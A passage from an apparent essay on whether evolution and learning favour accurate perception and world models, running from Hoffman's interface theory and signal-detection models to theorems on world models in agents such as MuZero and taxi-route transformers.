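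If *c* and *w* are equal, a population should gather half the facts when there are 4 harmful changes per generation, and 90 per cent when there are 100. The paper presents the model as only a sketch. The model gives a good reason for an animal to be well informed in an unstable environment, but it doesn't settle whether its perceptions should preserve the structure of the world, because information about payoffs can also be information about harmful changes.

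Prakash and colleagues reply to the general worry about change by saying that the payoffs at any moment are the same for both strategies, so Fitness-only still does at least as well. This is correct only under their assumption that both animals always know the current payoffs, but the sparrow doesn't always know them.

Animals can also need accurate information when only their own condition has changed. Angelucci and colleagues mention Barton Anderson's objection that organisms have to keep many quantities within limits. An animal with too little salt in its body should eat some, and one with too much should drink. A signal that meant only "bad" would be the same in both cases, so it wouldn't help the animal choose between eating salt and drinking.

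### Several goals and several senses

Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, argues that payoff-based signals do well only when one signal is enough to settle what to do. In his reconstruction of Hoffman's model, an animal chooses among three items, each with a quantity between 0 and 1. It perceives each quantity through one of four signals and picks the item whose signal is highest in a fixed ranking. If the payoff equals the quantity, the best signals preserve the order of the quantities and earn 0.74. If the payoff is a bell curve that peaks in the middle, the best order-preserving signals earn only 0.48, while payoff-based signals earn 0.67.

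He then adds a second source of information. Some bark beetles choose a tree by both its smell and the colour of its bark. In Martínez's model, the best concentration of a certain smell is 0.2 on dark trees and 0.8 on light ones, and the beetle meets both kinds equally often. A beetle whose signals fit only the light trees gets a payoff of 0.40, since the signals are useless half the time. A beetle whose signals are a compromise between the two kinds gets 0.44, because a concentration of 0.2 looks attractive to it even on a light tree. A beetle whose signals preserve the order of concentrations gets 0.66, because it can choose the lowest signal on dark trees and the highest on light ones. This advantage disappears only if the two best concentrations are so close that bark colour hardly matters.

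This comparison favours the order-preserving beetle because it is the only one that uses the colour of the bark. Suppose another beetle has one signal for concentrations near 0.2, a second for the rest of the lower half of the scale, and two similar signals for the upper half. These signals don't preserve order, but the beetle can earn about 0.65 if it ranks them differently on dark and light trees. Most of the improvement therefore comes from combining smell with colour. The smell signals have to distinguish concentrations that call for different choices on some trees, which they can do without preserving order.

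Berke and colleagues let perception evolve instead of comparing strategies they had designed. Their simulated animals saw each of 11 possible amounts of a resource as one of two colours. In each of 100 rounds, an animal saw between 2 and 11 items, worked out which colour had the higher average payoff for its current task, and picked an item of that colour. Animals that earned more had more offspring, which inherited their parents' way of assigning colours to amounts, with occasional mutations. An animal always knew its current task but couldn't change how it saw the amounts to suit it.

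After 1,500 generations with a single task, the most common way of seeing preserved order in only 8 per cent of simulations. This rose to 12 per cent with 5 tasks, more than half with 200 and 97 per cent with 2,000. Many of the randomly chosen tasks were similar, so an animal could need far fewer distinct goals than this. In other simulations, with two tasks, order-preserving perception won 91 per cent of the time when the payoff curves overlapped by about half, and every time when they overlapped by about a tenth. Chance can't explain these results, because only about one in a hundred of the possible ways to colour the amounts preserves order.

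The result depends on perception being inflexible. If the world looked different whenever our goals changed, we could have a separate payoff-based interface for each goal. Berke and colleagues think human vision doesn't work this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal after you have measured them. They accept that psychologists disagree about how much goals affect perception, so their conclusion is conditional. They also assume that similar amounts usually have similar payoffs, and that an animal has many more tasks than separate dimensions of perception. A beetle with few goals might have an interface like the one Hoffman describes.

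The winning animals' perception was accurate only in a coarse sense. They usually saw the lowest five or six amounts as one colour and the rest as the other, so they could tell whether there was a lot or a little of something, but nothing more exact.

Hoffman and Singh had considered that there might be many payoff functions. According to Berke and colleagues, they saw "no principled reason why" these would produce accurate perception, but called it an open question until someone had studied detailed models. Berke and colleagues simulated such models and give a reason, which is that when perception has to serve different goals, a distinction that is useless for one goal may be essential for another.

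Not every simulation supports the realists. In *The stimulus-to-perception connection* (2020), Thorn simulates agents that choose actions based on their perceptual states and receive payoffs that depend on the conditions in which they act. He studies which kinds of correspondence between perception and environment matter for the agents' success. Some results conflict with long-held views on this question, and he concludes that they cast doubt on the idea that perception gives us knowledge of the world's real structure.

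The frog with ten signals can do just as well even if its signals aren't ordered like the levels they stand for. Suppose we shuffle the signals, so that the one for level 3 resembles the one for level 9 more than the one for level 4. If the frog has learned how to respond to each signal separately, it will still earn 0.64 and 0.75. Order would help only while it was learning, because a frog that had done well at levels 4 and 6 could guess that level 5 was good too.

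### Truth or limited capacity

In the frog example, payoff and truth conflict only because the frog has fewer signals than there are salt levels. This limitation is realistic, since no animal can register every difference in its surroundings and each additional signal takes energy and time. Hoffman is therefore right that payoffs should influence which differences an animal perceives. Mark, Marion and Hoffman say that an interface does better chiefly because it is free to represent usefulness instead of reality, and less because it saves information. But if the frog could have ten signals without using more energy or time, this freedom would gain it nothing.

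A limited set of signals can still be accurate. The second frog's signal for good pools occurs when, and only when, the salt level is between 4 and 7. If we take it to mean that the level is in that range, its head-to-world and world-to-head reliability are both 100 per cent. The signal omits a lot without misrepresenting anything. Martínez likewise notes that an animal whose perceptions don't track objective features of the world may still track truths about what is useful to it.

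Hoffman and colleagues' example of an Australian beetle raises the same issue. Male jewel beetles try to mate with a certain kind of beer bottle, whose shiny brown glass resembles the wing cases of a female. One could say that the beetle mistakes the bottle for a female or, as Jonathan Cohen has pointed out, that it correctly perceives something shiny and brown and then does the wrong thing.

The theorem gives little support to Hoffman's most striking claim, that space, time and physical objects belong to our interface and not to reality. It compares two ways of using the same signals, so it can't show what kind of signals an animal will evolve, or whether the world resembles them. The frogs, beetles and simulated animals do differ in their signals, but each model includes a real quantity, such as a salt level, and the payoff-based signals still carry information about it. To conclude that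 space is unreal, Hoffman needs a reason to think our perceptions of space differ from the world more radically than the frog's perceptions of salt do.

### Whether the theory undermines itself

Hoffman's argument also seems to rely on what it denies. In his *Edge* essay he says that space, time, physical objects and causality are adaptations of our species and not insights into reality. But the theory of evolution describes physical organisms that compete for resources and leave descendants over time, and biologists support it with observations of fossils, finches and bacteria. If organisms and fossils are only icons, it is hard to see why we should believe that natural selection shaped our perception. The Psychonomic Society commentary *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* argues that the interface theory contradicts itself and leads to solipsism, the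 view that one can know only one's own mind.

Hoffman could answer that he is showing what follows from other people's assumptions. The published version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* presents the theorem this way, assuming that perception involves inferring the state of an objective world and showing that an animal would then do better without estimating the true state. But if our assumptions lead to an unacceptable conclusion, we know only that we must give up at least one of them. We might give up the claim that our perceptions are accurate, or we might give up the account of evolution, and with it the argument against accurate perception.

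He could also appeal to "universal Darwinism", the idea that selection can act on anything that is copied with variations, whether or not it is an organism in space. The mathematics would then remain true even if there were no frogs or pools. But the mathematics shows only that *if* things compete for payoffs of a certain kind, some will replace others. We still need evidence that our ancestors competed in that way, and that evidence comes through the senses.

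The difficulty is like the one Plantinga raises for naturalists, except that Hoffman uses evolution to argue for a theory of perception, not to show that we can't trust our faculties. The difficulty mainly affects his claims about space, time and objects. Someone who thinks only that a frog perceives salt levels as good or bad can still believe in frogs, salt and natural selection, and can test the idea by measuring the salt in the pools where the frog lays its eggs.

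## When forming beliefs does not pay at all

A frog that lays its eggs in the nearest pool doesn't need to perceive salt. In the example of the salty pools, its eggs would hatch 40 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a frog that can tell good pools from bad ones. But eyes and brains use energy, and if that reduced the second frog's success by more than 24 percentage points, the first frog would leave more descendants.

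Peter Godfrey-Smith wrote about how organisms should act on unreliable signals in "Signal, Decision, Action" (1991). He returned to the subject in "Adaptive plasticity" (1996), a chapter of his book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*, where he asks when an organism should use imperfect information about its surroundings and when it should ignore it and always do the same thing.

Sober (1994), in *The adaptive advantage of learning and a priori prejudice*, asks a similar question about beliefs. An organism that sees a tiger has to decide whether the tiger is dangerous. It could learn, for instance by noticing whether the tiger is wagging its tail, or it could have an "a priori prejudice" and believe that tigers are dangerous whatever it experiences.

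### The simplest case

Suppose that the environment has two possible states, and that the more common one holds with probability *P*. Each state has one suitable act, which pays 1, and the other act pays nothing. An organism that always performs the act suited to the common state gets an average of *P*. Another organism follows a cue that is right with probability *r* in either state, and using the cue costs *k*. It gets

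*rP* + *r*(1 − *P*) − *k* = *r* − *k*.

Following the cue is therefore better only if *r* − *k* > *P*.

If 80 per cent of tigers are dangerous, and a correct response is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, an organism that treats every tiger as dangerous averages 0.8. It should ignore a cue that is right 75 per cent of the time, even if using the cue takes nothing off its payoff. It should use a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time and takes off 0.05, because it would then average 0.85.

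The cue is right three times in four, but like the 60 per cent forecast in the umbrella example, it is too weak to change the best decision. Out of 100 tigers, it will indicate that 35 are harmless, and 20 of those will be dangerous. The organism therefore gains nothing by sensing the cue, and if the sensor used any energy, selection would favour organisms without it.

Sober's prejudiced organism would be right about 80 of the 100 tigers, compared with only 75 for a learner that followed the poor cue. In this case, ignoring the evidence leads to more true beliefs. But an organism that runs from every tiger may not need a belief about tigers at all, since the sight of one could be enough to make it run.

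### When the stakes or the environment change

One state often matters more than the other. Suppose the right act still gains 1 in the common state, which holds 80 per cent of the time, but gains some other amount in the rare state. The cue is free and correct 75 per cent of the time.

| Gain from the right act in the rare state | Best fixed response | Average from the fixed response | Average from following the cue |
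|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Act for the common state | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Either | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 | Act for the rare state | 4 | 3.6 |

As more depends on the rare state, the cue becomes worth using and then stops being so. When the right act in the rare state gains 20, the organism does best to act as though that state always held, like an animal that is poisonous whether or not a predator is near. A moderately reliable cue helps most when the two states are about equally important, given how often each occurs and how much depends on it.

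How the states follow one another also matters. An animal that repeats whatever would have worked last time is using the previous occasion as a cue. If each occasion is independent and *P* is 0.8, this cue is right 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time, so the animal would do better with a fixed response, which is right 80 per cent of the time. If the states come in long runs, so that today's state matches yesterday's 95 per cent of the time, the cue is right that often and is better than the fixed response. Learning from experience is therefore useful when conditions change too fast for inherited responses to keep up, but slowly enough for past conditions to predict present ones.

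Fixed responses are also riskier when a whole population meets the same state at once, as in a drought. Suppose an animal leaves 2 descendants in a year when it acts correctly and 0.1 when it doesn't. Animals that follow the 75 per cent cue average 1.525 descendants a year, while those with a fixed response average 1.62. But growth compounds from year to year. Over eight common years and two rare ones, a population with the fixed response grows by a factor of 2⁸ × 0.1² = 2.56. If the animals that follow the cue make their mistakes independently, their population grows by a factor of 1.525¹⁰, or about 68. Some of this advantage comes from the animals not all being wrong in the same year. Even without the cue, a population could grow about elevenfold if each animal independently prepared for the common state with a probability of about 83 per cent.

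*The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays* (Sterelny, 2001) accepts Richard Lewontin's argument that organisms often alter their environments and choose where to live. If 20 per cent of nights are cold, a rodent might find it useful to sense whether each night will be cold. But if it digs a burrow that stays warm on 95 per cent of nights, a cue worth 0.85 is no longer useful. Other species may also change the cues. When reed warblers throw out eggs that look unlike their own, selection favours cuckoos whose eggs resemble the warblers', and the warblers' cue becomes less reliable.

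Other animals are an especially changeable part of a learner's environment because they may respond to what it does. Smead (2015) uses evolutionary game theory to find when social interaction can favour learning even if nothing else in the environment varies. In the game of chicken, when half the drivers always go straight and half always swerve, both acts have an average payoff of 2. A driver gains nothing by learning only these proportions, but one who learns how each opponent drives can swerve for those who go straight and go straight at those who swerve, for an average payoff of 2.5. Such learning will begin to spread if doing it subtracts less than 0.5 from that payoff.

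But a driver who always goes straight gets 4 from every learner, because learners swerve for her. Suppose learning itself takes nothing off a driver's payoff, and when two learners meet, one goes straight and the other swerves. The population will then settle at 60 per cent who always go straight and 40 per cent learners. Everyone will average 1.6, which is less than before anyone could learn. Smead likewise concludes that we shouldn't expect learners who always make the best response to dominate a population. Other kinds of learner may do better, such as one that sometimes refuses to give way.

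### Evolving a sensor and a bias together

The formula *r* − *k* > *P* takes the cue's reliability as given. Godfrey-Smith drops this assumption in *The signal detection model* (1996), another chapter of his book. There, organisms can affect how reliable their cues are, and flexibility has disadvantages of its own. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, go further by modelling how sensors and decision rules evolve together.

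The main example is a jellyfish that detects predators by touch. The cue's strength follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when there is no predator and on *y* when there is one, so a larger *y* means a better sensor. Each unit of *y* uses metabolic energy. The jellyfish flees whenever the cue is stronger than a threshold *t*. The competing jellyfish has no sensor and always swims briskly, which protects it from predators but wastes energy.

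An unbiased jellyfish puts its threshold halfway between the two curves, at *y*/2. Bias is the distance from that point, *x* = *t* − *y*/2. Turner and colleagues call a jellyfish "gullible" if *x* is negative, because it flees on weak evidence, and "fastidious" if *x* is positive. Jellyfish with sensors can invade a population without them when

*γ*Φ(*x* + *y*/2) − Φ(*x* − *y*/2) > *κy*.

Φ(*x* + *y*/2) is the probability of staying calm when there is no predator, and Φ(*x* − *y*/2) is the probability of missing a predator when there is one. *γ* is the importance of avoiding needless flight relative to that of escaping predators, taking into account how often each situation occurs. It is close to 1 in what Turner and colleagues call a "complex" environment, where both matter about equally, and close to 0 in a "regular" one, where escaping matters far more. *κ* is the cost of the sensor relative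 to the importance of escaping.

In one of their examples, a predator is present a quarter of the time, *γ* is about 0.5 and *κ* is 0.1. With those payoffs, three jellyfish that have the same fairly poor sensor (*y* = 1.5) would do as follows:

| Jellyfish | Predators missed | False alarms when no predator is present | Overall error rate | Gain over always fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gullible (*x* = −0.5) | 11% | 40% | 33% | 0.44 |
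| Unbiased (*x* = 0) | 23% | 23% | 23% | 0.10 |
| Fastidious (*x* = 0.5) | 40% | 11% | 18% | −1.04 |

Only the jellyfish that makes the fewest errors would do better with no sensor. A poor sensor can therefore be worth having if it is combined with the right bias. This matters for the origin of sensing, since the first sensors were probably poor. Turner and colleagues find that more combinations of sensor and bias can succeed in complex environments, but some can also succeed in moderately regular ones.

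The model also helps explain why animals with keen senses often seem to disregard them. Selection improves the sensor when the two errors together do a lot of harm, and it increases the bias when one error does much more harm than the other, so a deadlier predator leads to both a better sensor and a stronger bias. Turner and colleagues suggest that something similar happened to mosquitoes that specialise in biting people, which are good at detecting human odours and very ready to attack when they smell one.

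If predators become deadlier, the effect on animals' sensors depends on how good those sensors already are. In one simulated change, *γ* falls from 0.86 to 0.43. Populations with good enough sensors and suitable biases then evolve better sensors, while the others lose theirs because always fleeing is now safer than relying on their sensors. Two populations in the same environment can end up with very different abilities. The model leaves out learning within a lifetime and conflicts between tasks, so it is a better guide to how sensing begins than to how intelligent animals use it.

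### Flexible behaviour without beliefs

Turner and colleagues define cognition so broadly that a sponge counts as cognitive if it releases its waste when the current is strong. Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis can also apply to very simple creatures. In *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, Lyon (2017) uses it to study bacteria, whose genomes tend to encode more signalling proteins when they live in more complex surroundings.

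Seth, in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, explains that Godfrey-Smith uses "complexity" to mean the variety of states an environment can be in. According to the thesis, complexity is necessary but not sufficient for cognition. Cognition has a role only if conditions that matter to the organism vary and remain connected to something it can observe. In the simplest case, *P* must not be too close to 1 and *r* must be high.

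Seth objects that the word "cognition" blurs the difference between what an animal does and how it does it. Konrad Lorenz found that a mother duck's various ways of caring for her ducklings had quite different triggers. An observer sees that these behaviors all concern the duckling, but nothing inside the duck needs to connect them. Seth also mentions research on how cricketers catch a ball. A player who runs in a way that keeps a certain measure of her upward gaze from accelerating will meet the ball before it lands, without having to work out where it will land.

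Sterelny's contrast between belief-like states and simple triggers is one way to draw the distinction. A belief-like state can help produce many kinds of behaviour, which Spurrett, in *The Natural History of Desire*, calls "response breadth". It also shows "robust tracking", which means it depends on several signs of the thing it tracks. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett 2018) gives the example of a reed warbler, who is more likely to reject an egg if she has not yet laid any herself that season, or if she has recently seen a cuckoo. Her internal state tracks cuckoo eggs fairly robustly, but if its only effect is to make her reject eggs, it has no response breadth, and she need not have a belief about cuckoos.

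Robust tracking is useful in what Sterelny calls a translucent environment, where the things that matter have no single reliable sign. Response breadth is useful when the same fact bears on many decisions. Suppose a correct response earns 1 point, and forming a representation subtracts 0.25 points once. If the representation is right 90 per cent of the time and a fixed response is right 80 per cent of the time, using the representation gains an average of 0.1 points per decision. It is therefore worth forming only if it will be used for three or more decisions.

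### Lookup tables and shortcuts in trained networks

Trained networks can also do without beliefs when their training situations repeat, because a lookup table then takes little capacity. A network that keeps seeing the same fifty sums can reduce its loss by storing fifty answers, and it may never learn to add. But there are 810,000 ways to pair two three-digit numbers. If the training sums come from all of these, a table of answers would take far more of the network's capacity than a procedure for adding.

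A shortcut is something between a lookup table and a model of the world. If a simple rule gives the right answer in 95 per cent of training examples, a better method can improve on it only in the other 5 per cent. The better method would also take up capacity, and the network may reduce its loss more by using that capacity for something else.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen documented such a shortcut in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They tested language models, including Google's BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. In the training examples, when every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first, the answer was usually yes. They wrote new pairs for which this rule fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT did well on the ordinary test but usually answered yes to pairs like this one. It did much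 better after they added similar pairs to its training data.

BERT's answer may have depended only on the overlap between the words, which it could have detected quite accurately, so the mistake doesn't show that BERT falsely believed that the doctor had paid the actor. BERT may even have represented who paid whom, but its original training may have done too little to make it use that information. A state that doesn't guide the answer isn't a belief on which the network is acting, so we need to test the network's internal states as well as its answers to tell these possibilities apart.

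## Whether having many goals forces an accurate model of the world

BERT could rely on word overlap because its training included only one kind of question, and overlap usually predicted the answer. Similarly, the frog that treated fresh and very salty water as the same did well only as long as laying eggs was its only task. Narrow tasks allow such shortcuts and distortions, so one might expect a system with enough different goals to need an accurate picture of the world.

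Theorists disagree about how far having many goals forces a system to model the world accurately. Some have proved that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of tasks must contain an accurate world model, while others have shown that an agent can plan very well with a model that is wrong about much of the world. A world model is an internal structure from which a system can work out how its environment is arranged and what would follow from an action, although people still use the term loosely, as Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*.

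### Averaging over many decisions

In the umbrella problem, you should carry the umbrella if your credence in rain is above 0.2. With hindsight, you lose 8 if you leave it at home and it rains, and 2 if you carry it on a dry day. Dividing both by 10 gives losses of 0.8 and 0.2. We can describe any choice between two acts this way, apart from a multiplier for the stakes. If the decision threshold is *q*, failing to prepare for something that happens loses 1 − *q*, and preparing for something that doesn't happen loses *q*.

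Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days. Anyone whose credence in rain is above 0.2 will carry the umbrella every day and lose 0.2 on each dry day, so her average loss is 0.14 a day whether her credence is 0.3 or 0.9.

Now suppose that she faces many decisions that depend on rain, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that her credence is always *p*. If it rains, she will have made the wrong choice wherever the threshold was above *p*. If it stays dry, she will have made the wrong choice wherever the threshold was below *p*. Her average losses are

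∫ₚ¹ (1 − *q*) d*q* = (1 − *p*)²/2 if it rains, and

∫₀ᵖ *q* d*q* = *p*²/2 if it doesn't.

This is exactly half the Brier score. It is the simplest case of a theorem that the statistician M. J. Schervish published in 1989.

| Credence in rain | Average loss with the umbrella decision only | Average loss with thresholds spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.105 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
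| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.285 |

If the umbrella is the only decision, a credence of 0.9 does better than one of 0.1, even though 0.1 is much closer to the real frequency. With many decisions, the accurate credence does best, and any other credence adds a loss of half the square of its distance from the real frequency. Small errors therefore matter very little. A credence that is wrong by 0.05 adds a loss of only 0.00125, so selection might not remove the error if doing so took much energy or capacity.

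Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, uses Schervish's theorem to give a practical reason for measuring accuracy with a strictly proper scoring rule. Some philosophers think that accuracy is all that makes a credence good. Their arguments work only if they use such a rule, and it is hard to say why they shouldn't use some other measure, such as the plain distance between a credence and the truth. Levinstein argues that someone who doesn't yet know what decisions she will face can score a credence by how much she expects to lose by acting on it. If she gives at least some weight to every possible threshold, her score will be strictly proper.

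Equal weights produce the Brier scoring rule, and extra weight near 0 and 1 produces the logarithmic rule. The weights vary because some differences in credence matter more to decisions than others. For example, Levinstein's decision about buying insurance depends on whether his credence that his house will burn down is 0.01 or 0.0001, but not on whether it is one in a million or one in ten million.

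The weights can also change which evidence is worth having. In another of Levinstein's examples, Alice is 50 per cent confident that her team has won. She could find out who was pitching, which would move her confidence to 75 or 25 per cent, or she could take a 20 per cent chance of learning the result. Finding out about the pitcher gives her a better expected Brier score, but the chance of learning the result gives her a better expected logarithmic score. Two processes that both reward accuracy could therefore favour different senses.

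The theorem assumes that neither a person's credence nor her action affects whether the event happens, and that a belief benefits her only by improving her choices. It therefore doesn't apply to the confident athlete or to the driver whose mistake makes others swerve. It also assumes that a single credence guides all the decisions. A creature with a separate habit for each decision could do just as well with no credence at all. So the theorem gives no reason why a creature with many purposes should have a credence that serves them all, only why such a credence should be accurate.

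### What an agent's choices reveal

More recent theorems start from what an agent can do, without assuming that it has credences. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that faces one decision and still chooses well when somebody changes its environment. They prove that an observer could reconstruct how the environment works from the agent's choices.

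The umbrella problem shows the basic method. Suppose we can prevent rain with probability *m*, and we tell the agent the value of *m*. The chance of rain is then 0.3(1 − *m*). A perfect agent will stop carrying the umbrella when this falls below 0.2, which happens when *m* passes one-third. If we know the agent's payoffs and see it switch at one-third, we can calculate that it would rain on 30 per cent of days without our intervention. Varying *m* plays the same role as varying the threshold in Schervish's theorem.

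If the agent is slightly worse than perfect, our estimate will be slightly off. For example, it might keep carrying the umbrella until *m* reaches 0.4, at which point leaving it at home would be better by 0.2 a day. We would then estimate the chance of rain at 33 per cent. Richens and Everitt call the difference between an agent's expected payoff and the best possible payoff its regret. They show that when regret is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to it.

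Their method also recovers causes. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. If the treatment lowers fever, a doctor who knows that infections cause fevers will realise that a patient without a fever may still have an infection. If the treatment cures infections instead, a normal temperature suggests that the infection has cleared. A doctor who had learned only that fever and infection go together could not tell these two cases apart.

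For almost all environments that meet their conditions, Richens and Everitt can recover the probabilities and causal relations of everything that influences the payoff. But the conditions are demanding. The agent must do well after changes to any variable in the environment and any random mixture of such changes. Its decision must not affect the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect they could drop this condition. If the agent's regret is larger, weak causal links may be impossible to recover.

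In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study an agent that acts repeatedly and changes its environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent receives a goal, such as fixing a machine by a series of steps, or a choice of goals, such as fixing the machine or finding an engineer. For every goal with at most *n* steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

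Richens and colleagues use either-or goals to work out probabilities from an agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a light 70 per cent of the time. We give the agent ten presses and let it aim for either "more than six lights" or "six or fewer". Each aim requires a different first move, so we can see which one the agent chooses. A perfect agent will aim for more than six. If we change the number to seven, it will aim for seven or fewer. From these two choices we can calculate that the light comes on between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. With 100 presses, we could narrow this to a range of one percentage point. A less competent agent might choose wrongly when both aims are about equally likely to succeed, so our estimate would be less precise.

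If *P* is the real probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a probability of 0.5, this gives the following limits:

| Longest goal | Success rate at least 90% of the best possible | Success rate at least 10% of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.25 | No useful limit |
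| 50 steps | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 500 steps | 0.03 | 0.10 |

An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have learned accurate probabilities, even if it fails most of the time. But for rare events, the error limit is much larger relative to the probability itself. With 50 steps and a success rate of at least 90 per cent of the best possible, the error limit for an event with a probability of 0.01 is about 0.02, so the agent could behave as though the event never happens.

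Richens and colleagues also prove that we can't recover any probability from an agent that pursues only immediate results. If it presses the left button to turn on the light, we might infer that the left button is more likely to work than the right one, but we can't tell whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. As in the umbrella problem with one threshold, the agent only has to get a comparison right.

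The result depends more on which goals an agent has than on how many. The proof uses only *n* either-or goals, but they must include long ones whose success depends on the probability in question. An agent with a million short or similar goals might reveal much less about that probability.

Real agents are also better at some things than others. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) deals with uneven competence by considering each possible step from one state to another separately, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that step. An agent might then have an accurate model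 of one part of its environment and a poor model of the rest. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the result also holds for agents that can't see everything.

### Information without a belief

When Richens and colleagues say an agent contains a world model, they mean that someone could calculate the probabilities from its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. They warn that their theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses a model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense.

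Suppose that the agent with the button is only a table. In one row, the number is six and the listed move is to aim for more than six lights. In another, the number is seven and the move is to aim for seven or fewer. We can work out from these rows that the light comes on about 70 per cent of the time. The table therefore contains information about the light, but it doesn't contain a belief about it, because the agent only looks up its next move and nothing in it represents the probability.

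Like a table of sums, such a table becomes impractical as the number of entries grows. With 20 states and 5 actions, each step could require any of 100 state-action pairs, so there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 50 steps. An agent that handled them all would have to reuse information. This makes an internal model more likely, but the argument depends on how much the agent can store, which is not part of the theorem. The agent also might not represent the probabilities in a form that anyone could recognise.

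Still, the theorems improve on an older result that people often cite for the same conclusion. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970 as "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that a good regulator responds to each state in a fixed way, and that this response could be the same for every state. A regulator that always did the same thing would then count as a model, even though its responses would carry no information about the state of its environment. In their own theorem, the agent's choices have to vary with the real probabilities.

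### Planning with a model that is partly wrong

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with limited capacity should model only what affects its plans, rather than try to model its environment as accurately as possible.

When such an agent considers an action, it adds the immediate reward it expects to the average value of the states that might follow, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight. Suppose states A, B and C are worth 10, 5 and 0, and a move leads to A a quarter of the time, B half the time and C a quarter of the time. The average value of the next state is 5. A model that always predicts B is wrong half the time, but it also gives 5. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent if they give the same results in all such calculations for a given set of policies and a given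 set of values.

The false model fails if the agent takes on another goal, for which B is worth 10 and the others are worth nothing. The move is then worth 5, but the false model values it at 10. A model that values the move correctly for both goals must give B a probability of one-half and the others one-quarter each. Grimm and colleagues prove that as we add policies and ways of valuing states, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, until only the true one is left.

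This seems to favour the view that many goals force accuracy. Before that point, however, trying to be accurate about everything can make an agent that can't represent everything worse at what it has to do. Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict the next state, in simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Agents did better with the value-equivalent models, especially when the models had little capacity.

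In a later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues consider only values that states could really have for an agent following some policy, given what the environment rewards. There may then be many models that are correct about the value of every policy but wrong about the world. An agent that planned perfectly with any of them would still behave optimally. For example, if the background of a video game never affects the score, a model can make any prediction about how the background will change.

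The two groups of theorems are compatible because having many policies is different from having many goals. *Proper Value Equivalence* lets the agent consider any policy but keeps the rewards the same, so some facts never matter. Richens and colleagues allow any state to be part of a goal, so every fact about how states follow one another can matter. We would expect an agent that plays a game only for points to ignore the background, but an agent that might have to turn the background blue to learn how it changes.

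DeepMind's MuZero is the best-known system of this kind. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that MuZero turns an image of the board or screen into a hidden state and plans by predicting how its own moves would change that state. It is trained to predict only what it needs for planning, which is the reward, the value of the position and which moves to consider. The hidden state doesn't have to match the real state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen. MuZero nevertheless played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level.

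This doesn't show that MuZero's model of chess is inaccurate. Almost any piece may affect who wins, so a system that predicts the winner well probably has to keep track of most of the board. When *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) trained a version of MuZero to also predict what it would observe, its model became slightly more accurate, but its behaviour was much the same.

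However, *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that MuZero's model is poor at evaluating policies unlike those it met in training. This does less harm than it might because MuZero also learns which moves are promising, so it mostly considers moves for which its model is more accurate. Since the model's errors concern moves MuZero rarely considers, rewarding it for winning will do little to correct them unless its opponents or goals change.

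### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks that could navigate Manhattan had an accurate map of it. They generated routes between real taxi pickup and drop-off points and wrote each route as a list of directions such as "north" and "east". They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. The real map had 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets.

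Vafa and colleagues trained one network on shortest routes. Given a new starting point and destination, it found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. Nearly all the turns it predicted were legal. In 91 per cent of cases, a probe (a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activations) correctly identified the junction the network had reached.

If a model makes legal turns when giving directions, that is only weak evidence that it has an accurate map of the streets. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it doesn't track the board. Different positions can allow the same next moves, so telling them apart may require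 looking many moves ahead.

So they also compared different routes to the same junction. If two taxis are at the same junction and have the same destination, the same directions should be open to both, however they got there. On this test, which they call compression, a perfect map would score 1. They also tested whether each network could distinguish different situations by the directions that were possible in each. This table gives the results for networks trained on shortest routes, on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and on random routes:

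| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Situations distinguished (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
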